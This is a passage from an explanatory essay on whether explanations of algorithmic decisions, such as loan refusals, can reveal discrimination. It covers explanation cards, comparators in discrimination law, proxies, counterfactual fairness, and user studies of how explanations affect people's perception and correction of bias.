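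Miller can accept most of this. He separates explaining a decision from justifying it, which means arguing that the decision was good without necessarily describing how the system made it. But a faithful explanation that nobody understands is useless to Ana. An explanation therefore has to be checked against the model for accuracy and tested on people for understanding. *The Right to Explanation in AI* summarises four principles from the US standards institute NIST, including separate requirements that the recipient should understand the explanation and that it should accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging to which the US Food and Drug Administration contributed, also assesses plausibility and faithfulness separately, and then usefulness.

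In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), Uwe Peters and Mary Carman reviewed more than 200 user studies and found that most had only Western participants, although their conclusions were about people in general. They also discuss psychological research in which Westerners tended to explain behaviour by what a person thinks and wants, while people in many other countries paid more attention to the situation. Research on human explanation has similar gaps. For example, Rozenblit and Keil first found the illusion of explanatory depth among graduate students at Yale.

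Miller's fourth finding partly answers this objection, because it already implies that explainers should adapt to their listeners. But a designer who relies on American studies to predict what users will find normal may choose the wrong foil for people elsewhere, and will discover the mistake only by testing the explanation on them. Tests of faithfulness avoid this problem because they involve no users.

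### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller later proposed showing people evidence instead of a recommendation because he had doubts about one common use of contrastive explanations. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always recommends something and defends it. Prudence asks what the other person has in mind, then gives evidence for and against it. Miller compares contrastive explanations to Bluster because they give reasons for the system's recommendation and against everything else. When he surveyed an audience of over 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence, since people may not make better decisions with the friend they prefer.

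His alternative, *evaluative AI*, is meant to help doctors explain a patient's symptoms, which is what they want to do. Explainable AI usually explains the computer's diagnosis instead. In Miller's example, a program for skin conditions starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely. The doctor picks one of them, a type of skin cancer called basal cell carcinoma. The program then lists the evidence for it (the colour, the scarring, the position on the back and occasional bleeding) and against it (the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour).

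Miller bases this design on research into how experts decide. Jenny Rudolph studied trainee anaesthetists and found that those who stuck to their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best ones quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

A program can calculate such evidence with a measure called *weight of evidence*:

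> weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose 80% of borrowers who repay have a clean payment record when they apply, compared with 40% of those who default. The ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive, so a clean record is evidence that Ana will repay. A ratio below 1 would give a negative weight, which would be evidence against repayment.

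Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this approach experimentally in *Towards the New XAI*. Participants who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than those given a recommendation or those given an explanation without a recommendation. But they were slightly more likely than the people given recommendations to rely on the system too little.

Weighing evidence also takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a recommendation, and Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that someone has time to consider and must answer for. A loan officer might make such decisions, but Ana has no decision to make about her application, and she still wants to know why the lender refused her. Miller also keeps his earlier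 findings, arguing that evidence, like explanations, should be contrastive, selective and causal.

### Stating what an explanation allows people to conclude

An applicant may also misunderstand a correct explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns 50,000 dollars a year and has 4,000 dollars in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her that a balance of 14,000 dollars would have been enough. She decides to raise her income to 55,000 dollars and save 5,000 a year for two years.

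Her plan assumes that a balance above 14,000 dollars would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more. She might also assume that the bank would give people like her the same advice. All of this may be true if the bank's model is simple, but any of it may be false if the model is complex, and she can't tell from the bank's explanation. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual provides no reliable information about how the model behaves if it holds only at one exact point and the same change would not work for similar applicants.

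They therefore propose that anyone providing an explanation add an *explanation card*, which sets out what people can and cannot conclude from the explanation. In their example, which uses a model trained on old German credit data, an applicant without savings is advised to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. According to the card, more than 100 marks would work too, and housing and other loans make no difference. But the advice no longer holds if the applicant opens a current account, which few applicants would guess might matter. Changing jobs or having more or fewer dependants could also alter the decision.

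A card for Ana could state that an income of at least 46,000 euros would be enough if she stayed in her job, kept the same address and missed no payments. It could add that a new job would reset her years in the job to zero.

Feature attributions need different warnings. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease in a 43-year-old patient. SHAP gives age a negative contribution for this patient and higher contributions for older patients, so the doctor concludes that the predicted risk rises with age. In one of their examples, the patient's predicted risk falls when only age increases, because changing the age also changes the contributions of other inputs. Their card therefore shows the range over which the prediction can move as age changes. If the range is very wide, the doctor can see that SHAP's figures for age don't support the conclusion.

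The cards combine an idea of what people tend to conclude with a mathematical check of whether they would be right. They also make the provider responsible for pointing out the limits, as Mittelstadt and colleagues recommended in 2019. Günther and colleagues have done the mathematics but leave user studies for later, so it isn't yet clear whether applicants draw these conclusions or whether a card would correct them. A card with many exceptions may also be harder to understand than the one-sentence explanation it accompanies.

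## Can an explanation show that a decision was discriminatory?

Ana may care more about whether the lender refused her because of her ethnicity than about what would have got her the loan. Suppose she belongs to an ethnic minority, while Ben belongs to the majority and otherwise differs from her only in living outside area A.

In law, this question is often contrastive. Phenomenal World (2019) discusses a test from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp*, an American employment case. The test is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". A test of whether the outcome would have been different but for race is called a *but-for test*. In 2020 the US Supreme Court required a plaintiff suing the cable company Comcast to prove that, but for race, the plaintiff would not have suffered its loss. In European and British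 law on direct discrimination, the complainant is compared with a *comparator*, a real or hypothetical person in a comparable situation who lacks the protected attribute.

A comparator is a foil that can confirm or rule out the protected attribute as the reason for a decision. Someone who claims discrimination needs this kind of foil because they already suspect that reason, whereas someone who asks an ordinary why-question doesn't know what the answer will be.

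### Choosing the comparator

If Ana asks "Why did you refuse me but accept Ben?", the only correct answer is that she lives in area A. If she asks "Why did you refuse me rather than accept me?", the lender can truthfully reply, without mentioning the area, that an income of 46,000 euros would have been enough under its formula.

Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations of this kind give decision-makers unchecked power, because they choose which inputs to mention. Whoever controls the explanation can make a biased model look fair. For example, a lender that fears its area rule is unlawful has a good reason to mention income instead.

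Barocas and colleagues also list assumptions behind such explanations that matter for discrimination, including that the model stays the same over time and that there are only two outcomes. If the lender quietly removes the area deduction before Ana complains, an explanation based on the new formula will not reveal the deduction. A lender could also accept both Ana and Ben but charge Ana more interest, and an explanation of what separates acceptance from refusal would not show the difference in rates.

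Asking about Ben avoids the evasive answer, but Ana has to know that Ben exists, and applicants seldom see one another's files. The lender could also object that Ben is the wrong comparator because he lives somewhere else. It might propose Hugo, who belongs to the majority but matches Ana in everything else, including living in area A. Hugo also scored 44 and was refused. If the right comparator must share Ana's address, her ethnicity made no difference to the decision.

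Both comparisons are accurate. Ben's case shows that the area changed the decision, and Hugo's shows that the formula treats people in the same area alike. Neither shows whether the deduction puts the minority at a disadvantage, because that depends on who lives in area A. Suppose 60% of minority applicants and 10% of majority applicants live there (invented figures). The deduction then lowers scores by an average of 3.6 points for minority applicants and 0.6 for majority applicants.

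### A gap without a suspicious input

Now suppose the lender drops the area deduction:

> score = income in thousands of euros + 2 × years in the current job − 10 × missed payments

Ana scores 50 and gets the loan. But suppose male and female applicants have the same incomes and payment records, and differ only in how long they have been in their jobs. The men average 5 years and the women 2, because more of the women have left jobs to look after children. The women's average score is then 2 × 3 = 6 points lower than the men's, the same as the old deduction.

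Farah is one of these women. She earns 40,000 euros, has missed no payments and has been in her job for 2 years, so she scores 44 and the lender refuses her. She can ask several questions and get a correct answer to each:

| Farah's question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me rather than accept me? | You needed 3 more years in your job, or 6,000 euros more income. |
| Why did you refuse me but accept Ben? | Ben has been in his job 3 years longer. |
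| Would you have accepted a man with my income, job history and payment record? | No, he would also have scored 44. |

None of these answers reveals that women as a group score lower. A man with 2 years in his job would receive the same explanation as Farah. To see the pattern, somebody must collect many scores and know which applicants are women. Even then, the lender might be able to justify the rule.

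### The input fallacy

Organisations often defend a model by pointing out what information it doesn't use. In 2019, after a man complained that his credit limit was twenty times his wife's, the bank Goldman Sachs replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Gillis (2022) argues in *The Input Fallacy* that such replies prove very little. The fallacy is the belief that regulators can prevent a machine-learning model from discriminating by controlling which inputs it uses.

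The simplest form of control is to remove the protected attribute. Gillis tested how well this hides the attribute, using a Boston dataset of mortgage applications. An algorithm used the other columns to predict whether an applicant was older than the local median age. It scored 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the columns were traditional ones for mortgage lending, and Gillis expects that newer kinds of data, such as shopping records, would reveal more.

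These results show that a model could infer someone's age, but they don't prove that it does. Gillis thinks the risk is greatest when the attribute itself helps to predict default. Older borrowers, for example, are more likely to die before they repay a loan, so a model trained on purchases may learn to recognise the purchases of older people. If an attribute matters only because it stands in for something else, such as wealth, better data on wealth make the attribute less useful to the model.

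A stricter rule would remove proxies as well. Gillis trained one model without race, and another without race or the ten inputs most strongly correlated with it. The gap in median predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers was smaller in the second model but did not disappear. Some of the narrowing was only because the second model had fewer inputs and so distinguished less between borrowers of any kind. Gillis had to simulate which borrowers defaulted, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real lenders. But a gap can remain after proxies are removed, because many inputs that each correlate weakly with race can together contain a lot of information about it.

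Proxies are also hard to define. One definition is an input that is useful only as a stand-in for the protected attribute. Even a postcode may not meet that definition, since house prices change differently from place to place and affect who defaults. A definition based on correlation alone would cover most of the inputs lenders have always used, including income.

Removing race can even increase the gap. In another of Gillis's simulations, able people default less and ability is equally common in every group, but the lender can see only whether someone went to college. Colleges discriminate against minority applicants, so not having gone to college is weaker evidence of low ability for a minority borrower. A model without data on race treats all borrowers who didn't go to college alike and overestimates the risk of the minority borrowers among them. When Gillis added race to the model, the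 predicted risks of the two groups moved closer together.

An explanation of the second model would list race among the reasons, and a court might well see that as direct discrimination, even though the model used race in a way that helped minority borrowers on average. Gillis doubts that the law permits this use of race. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model is fair, or which group it harms, just from whether an explanation mentions a protected attribute.

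Some legal scholars still think that testing inputs can work. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes an Input Accountability Test based on American employment law. As Gillis describes it, the test divides each input into a part that predicts the outcome, such as repayment, and a remainder. If the remainder correlates with a protected attribute, the organisation must not use the input. For Farah's lender, the test would allow points for years in the job only if the part of that input unrelated to repayment were also unrelated to sex.

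Gillis objects that the test needs a good theory of what makes people repay, and that some of the most important factors, such as wealth, are usually missing from the data. With hundreds of inputs, people cannot judge how each one relates to the theory. The test also requires data on which applicants belong to which group, so even its supporters do not rely on explanations of single decisions.

Gillis criticises rules about which inputs a model may use, but a faithful explanation also shows how much each input counted. That is valuable when the protected attribute is an input. An accurate account of the Finnish credit score would have shown that men lost points for being men, just as Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals showed that a model used law students' race. Explanation is much weaker evidence when information about race or sex is spread across many permitted inputs. For those cases,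 Gillis wants regulators to run a lender's pricing rule on a set of test borrowers and compare the results across groups, which is a form of outcome audit.

### Can a person's race or sex be switched?

The third answer to Farah held everything except her sex constant, which may have been the wrong comparison. If she had been a man, she might have stayed in her previous job, and would then have more than 2 years in her current job.

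Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed *counterfactual fairness* in 2017 to take such effects into account. As Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, summarise it, a prediction must stay the same when the person's protected attribute changes "in a causally consistent way". In symbols, the following must hold for every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′ of the attribute:

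> P(Ŷ with A set to a = y, given x and a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y, given x and a)

- A is the protected attribute, and a is the value the person really has.
- x is everything else the data record about the person.
- Ŷ is the model's prediction, recalculated after the attribute has changed and its effects have worked through to the other inputs.
- P is a probability, because the data usually leave some doubt about what is particular to the person.

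The calculation for Farah resembles the one that Karimi and colleagues use to find the side effects of a pay rise. It needs a causal model of the applicants' lives, and this one assumes that sex affects years in the job and nothing else:

1. Work out what is particular to Farah. Her 2 years equal the women's average, so nothing about her raises or lowers the figure.
2. Change her sex and let the effects follow. The average for men is 5 years, so she would have 5 years too.
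3. Run the lender's formula again. Her score is 40 + 10 = 50, and she gets the loan.

The decision changes, so the formula fails the test even though sex is not one of its inputs. The test can therefore detect a proxy that ordinary counterfactual explanations miss, but the result depends entirely on the causal model. If the women in the data had spent less time in their jobs only because they were younger on average, somebody would have to decide whether a causally consistent change of sex should also change Farah's age.

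Later versions allow some effects of the attribute and forbid others. For example, a lender might argue that it may count years in the job, even if sex affected them, but nothing else that depends on sex. Popoola and Sheppard describe such *path-specific* methods as blocking some causal paths from the attribute to the decision and leaving "admissible" ones open. A second Phenomenal World essay from October 2019 points out that these methods still begin by toggling race between black and white on a causal diagram, then keep the effects that travel along paths somebody has deemed fair. The mathematics cannot determine which paths are fair.

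The legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects this approach entirely. She argues that it treats race like a drug in a clinical trial, where researchers imagine two people, neighbourhoods or schools that are identical except for their race and measure the "treatment effect". In her view, no such effect can be isolated, because race consists of social meanings and practices and would not be race without them. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) similarly argues that a race someone could switch on and off without changing anything else would be little more than skin colour.

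Gillis cites research on old American appraisal maps, which gave the lowest rating to areas with even a small black population. A bank that refused to lend to anyone in those areas would also have refused a white person at the same address, so a but-for test that holds the address constant would find no effect of race on the decision. Yet the bank would have been avoiding those areas because black people lived there. Someone defending the test could reply that the right question is whether the appraisers would have rated the area higher if its residents had been white. That question gives the right answer here, but to know that it is the right one, we must already know how race and housing were connected.

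This is close to Kohler-Hausmann's own conclusion. She calls discrimination a *thick ethical concept*, one that both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. Calling a decision discriminatory therefore requires an account of what the social category consists of and a moral theory of what is fair in that area of life. Even a carefully measured causal effect provides neither. She and the philosopher Lily Hu extended the discussion to sex and machine learning in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020).

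Defenders of causal methods have answered in different ways. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, by the philosopher Naftali Weinberger, distinguishes two attempts to keep them:

- Change what the decision-maker believes about someone's race instead of the race itself. Researchers can send an employer the same CV under two names, one more common among white people and one more common among black people.
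- Treat race as a cluster of components, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, and study the effect of changing each one separately.

Weinberger finds neither satisfactory, but he doesn't accept Kohler-Hausmann's conclusion that causal models are unsuitable. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) cites his work as a defence of causal models but takes a different approach. It treats race as a higher-level description of more specific features, so researchers have to state which features they think make up race, and others can then challenge that list.

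Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question the first of the two attempts, which they call the predominant view among causal inference researchers. Those researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with direct discrimination ("disparate treatment"). Hu and Kohler-Hausmann observe that if the two were the same, studies of this effect could establish or discredit claims of discrimination. An experiment that found no effect could then count heavily against someone with a genuine complaint.

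The dispute is less of an obstacle for software than for people, since an auditor can change one input and run the program again. If an applicant's score rises when a man's name replaces a woman's on the same CV, the auditor can conclude that the name affected the score without needing a theory of gender. The difficulty returns when the auditor has to interpret a finding of no effect. Changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity won't alter the score if the formula doesn't use that field, but this doesn't prove that the formula is fair.

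In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart take a practical position between the two sides. They give researchers principles for stating the assumptions and choices that counterfactuals about social categories usually leave out. For Farah, these would include which parts of her life change with her sex, and who decided that. Stating them would not settle whether the lender discriminated, but it would let a court see the assumptions and choices it was being asked to accept.

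### What explanation tools have found

Some researchers make far larger claims for explanation. Baker and Xiang (2023) conclude in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* that it is an essential foundation for every aspect of responsible AI, including fairness. For *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) collected such claims from 175 articles and sorted them into seven types. The broadest is that explanation helps to achieve fairness, with no mention of what kind of fairness or for whom. Three more are that explanation helps people report unfairness in a model, find its source, and reduce it. The other three concern how people judge fairness, how fair a system seems to them, and whether they can put their own idea of fairness into practice.

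Deck and colleagues found many of the claims vague or poorly matched to what the methods can do. They argue that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, because anyone with the right data can compare error rates between groups without explaining any decision, and a perfectly transparent model can still be unfair. Their survey covers what researchers say and doesn't measure how often the tools succeed. The three claims about models are specific enough to test separately.

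**Reporting unfairness.** In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) checked whether four explanation methods had features for finding bias. They applied LIME, IBM's toolkit AI Explainability 360, the importance scores from a random forest model, and the weights of a simple linear model to records of American defendants from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. All four identified influential inputs. None had a feature for examining the effect of attributes that the user marks as sensitive, and only IBM's toolkit compared accuracy between groups. They recorded whether a feature existed, not how well it worked, and toolkits may have gained features since 2021.

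According to the weights of the linear model, one of the simplest methods, being under 25 and being African American did most to raise a defendant's chance of a "high risk" label. Alikhademi and colleagues note that a user could easily overlook proxies in the list of weights, because it doesn't identify which inputs are related to race.

An explanation can also reveal unfairness that a comparison of outcomes would miss. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except that one belongs to group A and the other to group B. The lender accepts both, but the model weighs debt more heavily against the applicant from group A and income more heavily in favor of the applicant from group B. The lender may then refuse another applicant from group A who has slightly more debt, but accept an otherwise identical applicant from group B.

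In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) tries to identify the individual rejections that protected attributes caused. The tool changes each candidate's sex, race and age group to those of the advantaged groups, keeps the qualifications the same and scores the candidate again. If the decision changes, the tool flags it for a person to review.

Barach had no access to a real hiring system, so the test used a public dataset on American incomes and treated earning over $50,000 as passing the first round. A model trained on this data, with sex, race and age among its inputs, selected women at 7.8% of the rate for men. Changing the protected attributes altered 8.0% of its decisions. A reviewer who checked the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score would have found 55% of the candidates who lost a place because of those attributes. A reviewer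 who checked members of disadvantaged groups instead would have found 6%.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Barach defines a biased decision as one that changes when the tool changes the attributes, and then measures how well the size of that same change identifies biased decisions, so a good result is unsurprising. The direction of the changes is also odd. Only 0.9% of all decisions went from rejection to selection, so most of the altered decisions must have gone from selection to rejection. That should not happen if the tool gave everyone the values that the model favoured, so at least one of the values it assigned was evidently a disadvantage.

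The explanations that accompany the flags are incomplete too. One rejected candidate scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 with the other attributes, a difference of about 38 points. The tool attributed 9.8 points to her sex, 7.2 to her age and 4.5 to her race, which add up to 21.5. The 38-point difference comes from the model itself, whereas the individual figures come from a simpler model that approximates it. The candidate would have good evidence that these attributes mattered, but poor evidence of how much each one mattered.

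**Reducing unfairness.** Barach also reversed every flagged decision to see how much of the disparity would disappear. This report compares the results with the American *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's.

| Comparison | Selection ratio before | After reversing flagged decisions | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, income data | 0.078 | 0.449 | 0.80 |
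| Non-white and white people, income data | 0.386 | 0.582 | 0.80 |
| African American and white defendants, COMPAS data | 0.645 | 0.703 | 0.80 |

All three ratios improved but still fell short. Barach attributes this to education and working hours, which the tool treats as legitimate qualifications but which are themselves related to sex and race. This is Farah's problem in real data. The tool finds how the model uses the attributes that somebody has told it to change, and leaves the others unchanged. The remaining gap isn't necessarily unlawful, because an employer may be able to justify asking for certain qualifications, but labelling them "merit" in advance assumes that they are justified.

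Deck and colleagues quote a similar warning about repairs based on explanations. Such repairs tend to produce "colourblind" models, which ignore the protected attribute even if they receive it. The repairs may therefore have the same weakness as deleting the attribute's column.

### Worse explanations for some groups

Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that explain a complex model by training a simple one to imitate it. It measures *fidelity*, or how closely the simple model's predictions match the complex model's. Fidelity is only one part of faithfulness, since two models can make the same prediction for different reasons.

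They tested four such methods, including LIME and SHAP, on two kinds of complex model and four datasets on incomes, the American bar exam, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups. For disadvantaged groups it was often significantly lower than the overall average, by as much as 21%. A developer who checks only the average could therefore approve a method that works badly for a minority.

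These errors matter especially when someone uses the explanation to check for discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a simple equation about the gap between two groups' approval rates:

> gap in the imitation = gap in the real model + (average error for the first group − average error for the second)

In the proof, each of the imitation's predictions equals the real model's prediction plus an error. Averaging the predictions within each group and subtracting one average from the other shows that the imitation's gap equals the real gap plus the difference between the groups' average errors. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while the imitation approves 55% of men and 50% of women. The average errors are −5 points for men and +10 for women, so the gap shrinks by 15 points, from 20 to 5. The imitation could still agree with the real model on more than 90%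 of decisions, but anyone who judged the bank by it would miss three quarters of the gap.

If an imitation's errors are equally large and in the same direction for both groups, they cancel out when the groups are compared, so even an inaccurate imitation can show the true gap. High average fidelity is neither enough nor strictly necessary to show that gap, so an auditor has to measure the errors for each group.

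Balagopalan and colleagues reduced the differences in fidelity by giving more weight to poorly explained groups when they trained the imitation. The improvement depended on the dataset and the method, and some differences remained. In a simulation with simulated decision-makers, larger differences in fidelity led to larger differences in the accuracy of decisions between groups. This doesn't show how a real loan officer would respond to a poor explanation of Farah's score.

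## Do people who see an explanation notice unfair decisions?

An accurate explanation can prevent discrimination only if the person reading it recognises the problem and then decides differently. Some experiments measure how fair people think a system is, and others measure how fair people's decisions are when they use its advice. The two kinds of experiment often give different results, because people may call a system unfair and follow it anyway, or override it and make just as many mistakes.

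### Which explanations seem fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, measured only perceived fairness. They wrote fictional cases in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, or froze their bank account. Sarah, for example, is 35, drives 800 miles a month and has had one accident, which was not her fault. The computer denies her the cheapest premium and gives one of four kinds of explanation:

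- a feature attribution
- a counterfactual explanation
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or income
- a similar past case, such as Claire, a 38-year-old driver who had an accident the following year

Participants rated, among other things, whether the process was fair and whether Sarah deserved the outcome. In a study of 325 people who each saw one kind of explanation or none, the kind made little difference to their ratings. Another 65 people compared all four kinds for the same refusal and rated explanations based on similar cases as less fair, especially compared with counterfactuals. Interviews with 19 people suggest why. One objected that an employee might do well even though a similar colleague had done badly.

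People who are refused a loan usually get one explanation, so the larger study is closer to real life. But Binns and colleagues invented both the decisions and the explanations, so they could not test whether people recognised a decision that really was unfair.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) could test this in *Explaining Models* because they used a real model with a known bias. They trained it on COMPAS records with race among the inputs, then trained a second model on data altered to reduce the racial bias. Each of 160 Americans recruited online rated the fairness of six predictions from one of the models. For two of the six, changing the defendant's race would have changed the prediction.

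Participants rated the biased model as less fair than the corrected one, and those two cases as less fair than the other four. Explanations of individual cases showed the difference between cases better than general descriptions of the model did. Counterfactuals seemed to work best, such as the statement that Nolan would have received a low-risk prediction if he had been white.

However, such statements lowered the biased model's fairness ratings only among participants who already thought it wrong to use race, not among the third who considered it fair or had no firm view. The advantage specific to counterfactuals also became statistically significant only after the researchers took these opinions into account. Race changed the prediction for only 23 of about 1,000 defendants, so someone who checked a few cases at random would probably have seen none of these.

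### Overriding advice that looks sexist

People can notice that a model uses gender without knowing which of its recommendations are wrong. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Participants saw an AI's recommendation for each biography and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The AI made six mistakes, classifying three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

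One group saw no explanation. A second saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "students", and a third saw highlighted words related to gender, such as pronouns and "husband". The highlighted words came from two different models, but the researchers had chosen biographies for which both models made the same recommendation, so all three groups received equally biased advice.

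Participants rated the AI's fairness 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 when they saw job-related words and 2.5 when they saw gender-related ones. They were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gender-related words, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary. But the extra overrides were no more accurate. All three groups got between 57% and 59% of the answers right, with no significant difference, and someone who always copied the AI would have got 57% right.

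Without an explanation, participants mistook female professors for teachers 41% of the time and male professors 22% of the time, a gap of 19 points. Explanations that showed gender-related words reduced the gap to 10 points, partly because participants made more mistakes about men. Explanations that showed job-related words seemed fairer, but they increased the gap and so made decisions less fair, even though the advice was identical.

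The gender-related words might have helped less with a different AI. All six of this AI's mistakes followed the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers, so participants who went against the stereotype narrowed the gap even when they were wrong about the individual.

### A women's college instead of a woman

People can easily object to a model's use of gender when the word "gender" appears in the explanation. A proxy for gender is harder to spot, because the reader has to know that it is related to gender and suspect that the model uses it that way. It may also look like a good reason for the decision. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations by showing some participants each loan applicant's gender and others the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

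The experiment had 350 American participants and used real loan records with invented genders and universities. It went as follows:

1. Participants judged whether ten applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that favoured men. It predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would do so. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had counted.
2. The researchers told everyone that the model accepted women at only about 65% of the rate for men. Some of those who saw universities also received a chart showing which ones were mostly attended by women.
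3. Participants judged ten more applicants.

The table shows which changes were statistically significant. "Gap" means the difference between the rates at which participants accepted men and women.

| Comparison | Gender shown: perceived fairness | Gender shown: gap | University shown: perceived fairness | University shown: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, compared with none | Lower | Wider | No clear change | Wider |
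| After a bias warning, without explanations | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| After a bias warning and the university chart, without explanations | Not tested | Not tested | Lower | No clear change |
| After a bias warning, with explanations | No clear change | No clear change | Lower | Narrower |
| After a bias warning and the university chart, with explanations | Not tested | Not tested | Lower | Narrower |

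Explanations helped people notice the bias only when gender was visible, but in both versions, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise unfair advice instead of questioning it. Some participants who saw explanations wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", whereas those without explanations relied on their own opinion of the university. Even after the warning, one participant wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to". Wang and colleagues had also found that explanations made people's decisions less fair, and that the effect continued after the AI's advice and explanations were gone.

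Telling people about the proxy helped them notice the bias, but it changed their decisions only if they also had explanations, probably because they could then see how much a women's college had counted against a particular applicant. One participant who received the bias warning without the university chart thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to tell whether the prediction was biased. Some who received the chart struggled to remember which colleges were for women.

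The improvement mostly undid the harm that the explanations had caused. People who had both explanations and warnings were more aware of the bias than people who had neither, but their decisions were no more equal. Everyone received a warning between the rounds, so practice may also account for some of the change.

Participants who made fairer decisions by accepting more women became about one percentage point less accurate, because the researchers had made gender a predictor of repayment in their data. As in the Finnish credit case, the law may forbid a distinction even if it is statistically useful.

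### Putting the bias on the screen

A warning might work better if it appeared next to every recommendation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 Americans, half of them black and half white, who decided whether to grant prisoners parole. Each participant made decisions without AI advice, with it, and with it plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias and the inputs that contributed to that bias. The advice was equally accurate for all groups, and the bias figures were random numbers.

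The researchers measured how far each participant's accuracy differed between black and white prisoners. The average difference was 27 percentage points when participants worked alone, 17 when they had advice and 11 when they also had the chart. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

The fall is probably due to the number of decisions participants made, which rose from 8 alone to 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. Small samples produce larger differences by chance. Someone with no bias who got 60% of decisions right would show average differences of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the experiment found no significant effect of the unequal numbers. But the experiment's results are close to what chance would produce, so they are very weak evidence that the chart made anyone fairer.

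Most of these participants were amateurs, but professionals may not resist biased advice any better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias in their hiring and lending decisions but did not eliminate it. Making the advice fairer therefore reduced bias more than relying on people to correct it.

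In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs with advice from simulated AI systems that preferred certain races. Their decisions mirrored the AI's bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect unconscious bias. Neither experiment set out to measure the effect of explanations, but both show that people readily follow the kind of advice that explanations are supposed to help them correct.

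### Accurate details that hide the bias

An organisation can also make bias harder to notice without lying. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the American bar exam. It predicted that every black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the model's accuracy of 93.7% is less impressive than it sounds.

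They showed 83 people eight candidates and the model's predictions, with one of three amounts of information:

- The basic version gave the candidate's details and stated that university computer scientists had built the model.
- The second version added figures about the model's accuracy.
- The full version also showed how the candidate's grades and other details compared with everyone else's, and the real exam results of three similar candidates.

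All the added information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and sex. The real exam results even made this harder to notice, because most of the black men in the data had passed.

People who saw the full version agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89% of the time, compared with 75%. They also trusted it more than the basic group did. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the basic group mentioned a problem with race or sex, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out exactly which inputs the model used.

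The effect on perceived fairness was less consistent. People who saw more information rated the model as fairer towards different races, but the groups' ratings did not differ significantly on sex, overall bias or ethics. Correll and colleagues left out any explanation that showed how much weight the model gave to race and sex, so their experiment doesn't show how many people would have noticed the bias with a relevant explanation. It does suggest that the amount of information an organisation provides is a poor measure of its openness. The extra details had much the same effect as the irrelevant brain facts that made circular explanations more satisfying.

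### Comparing groups directly

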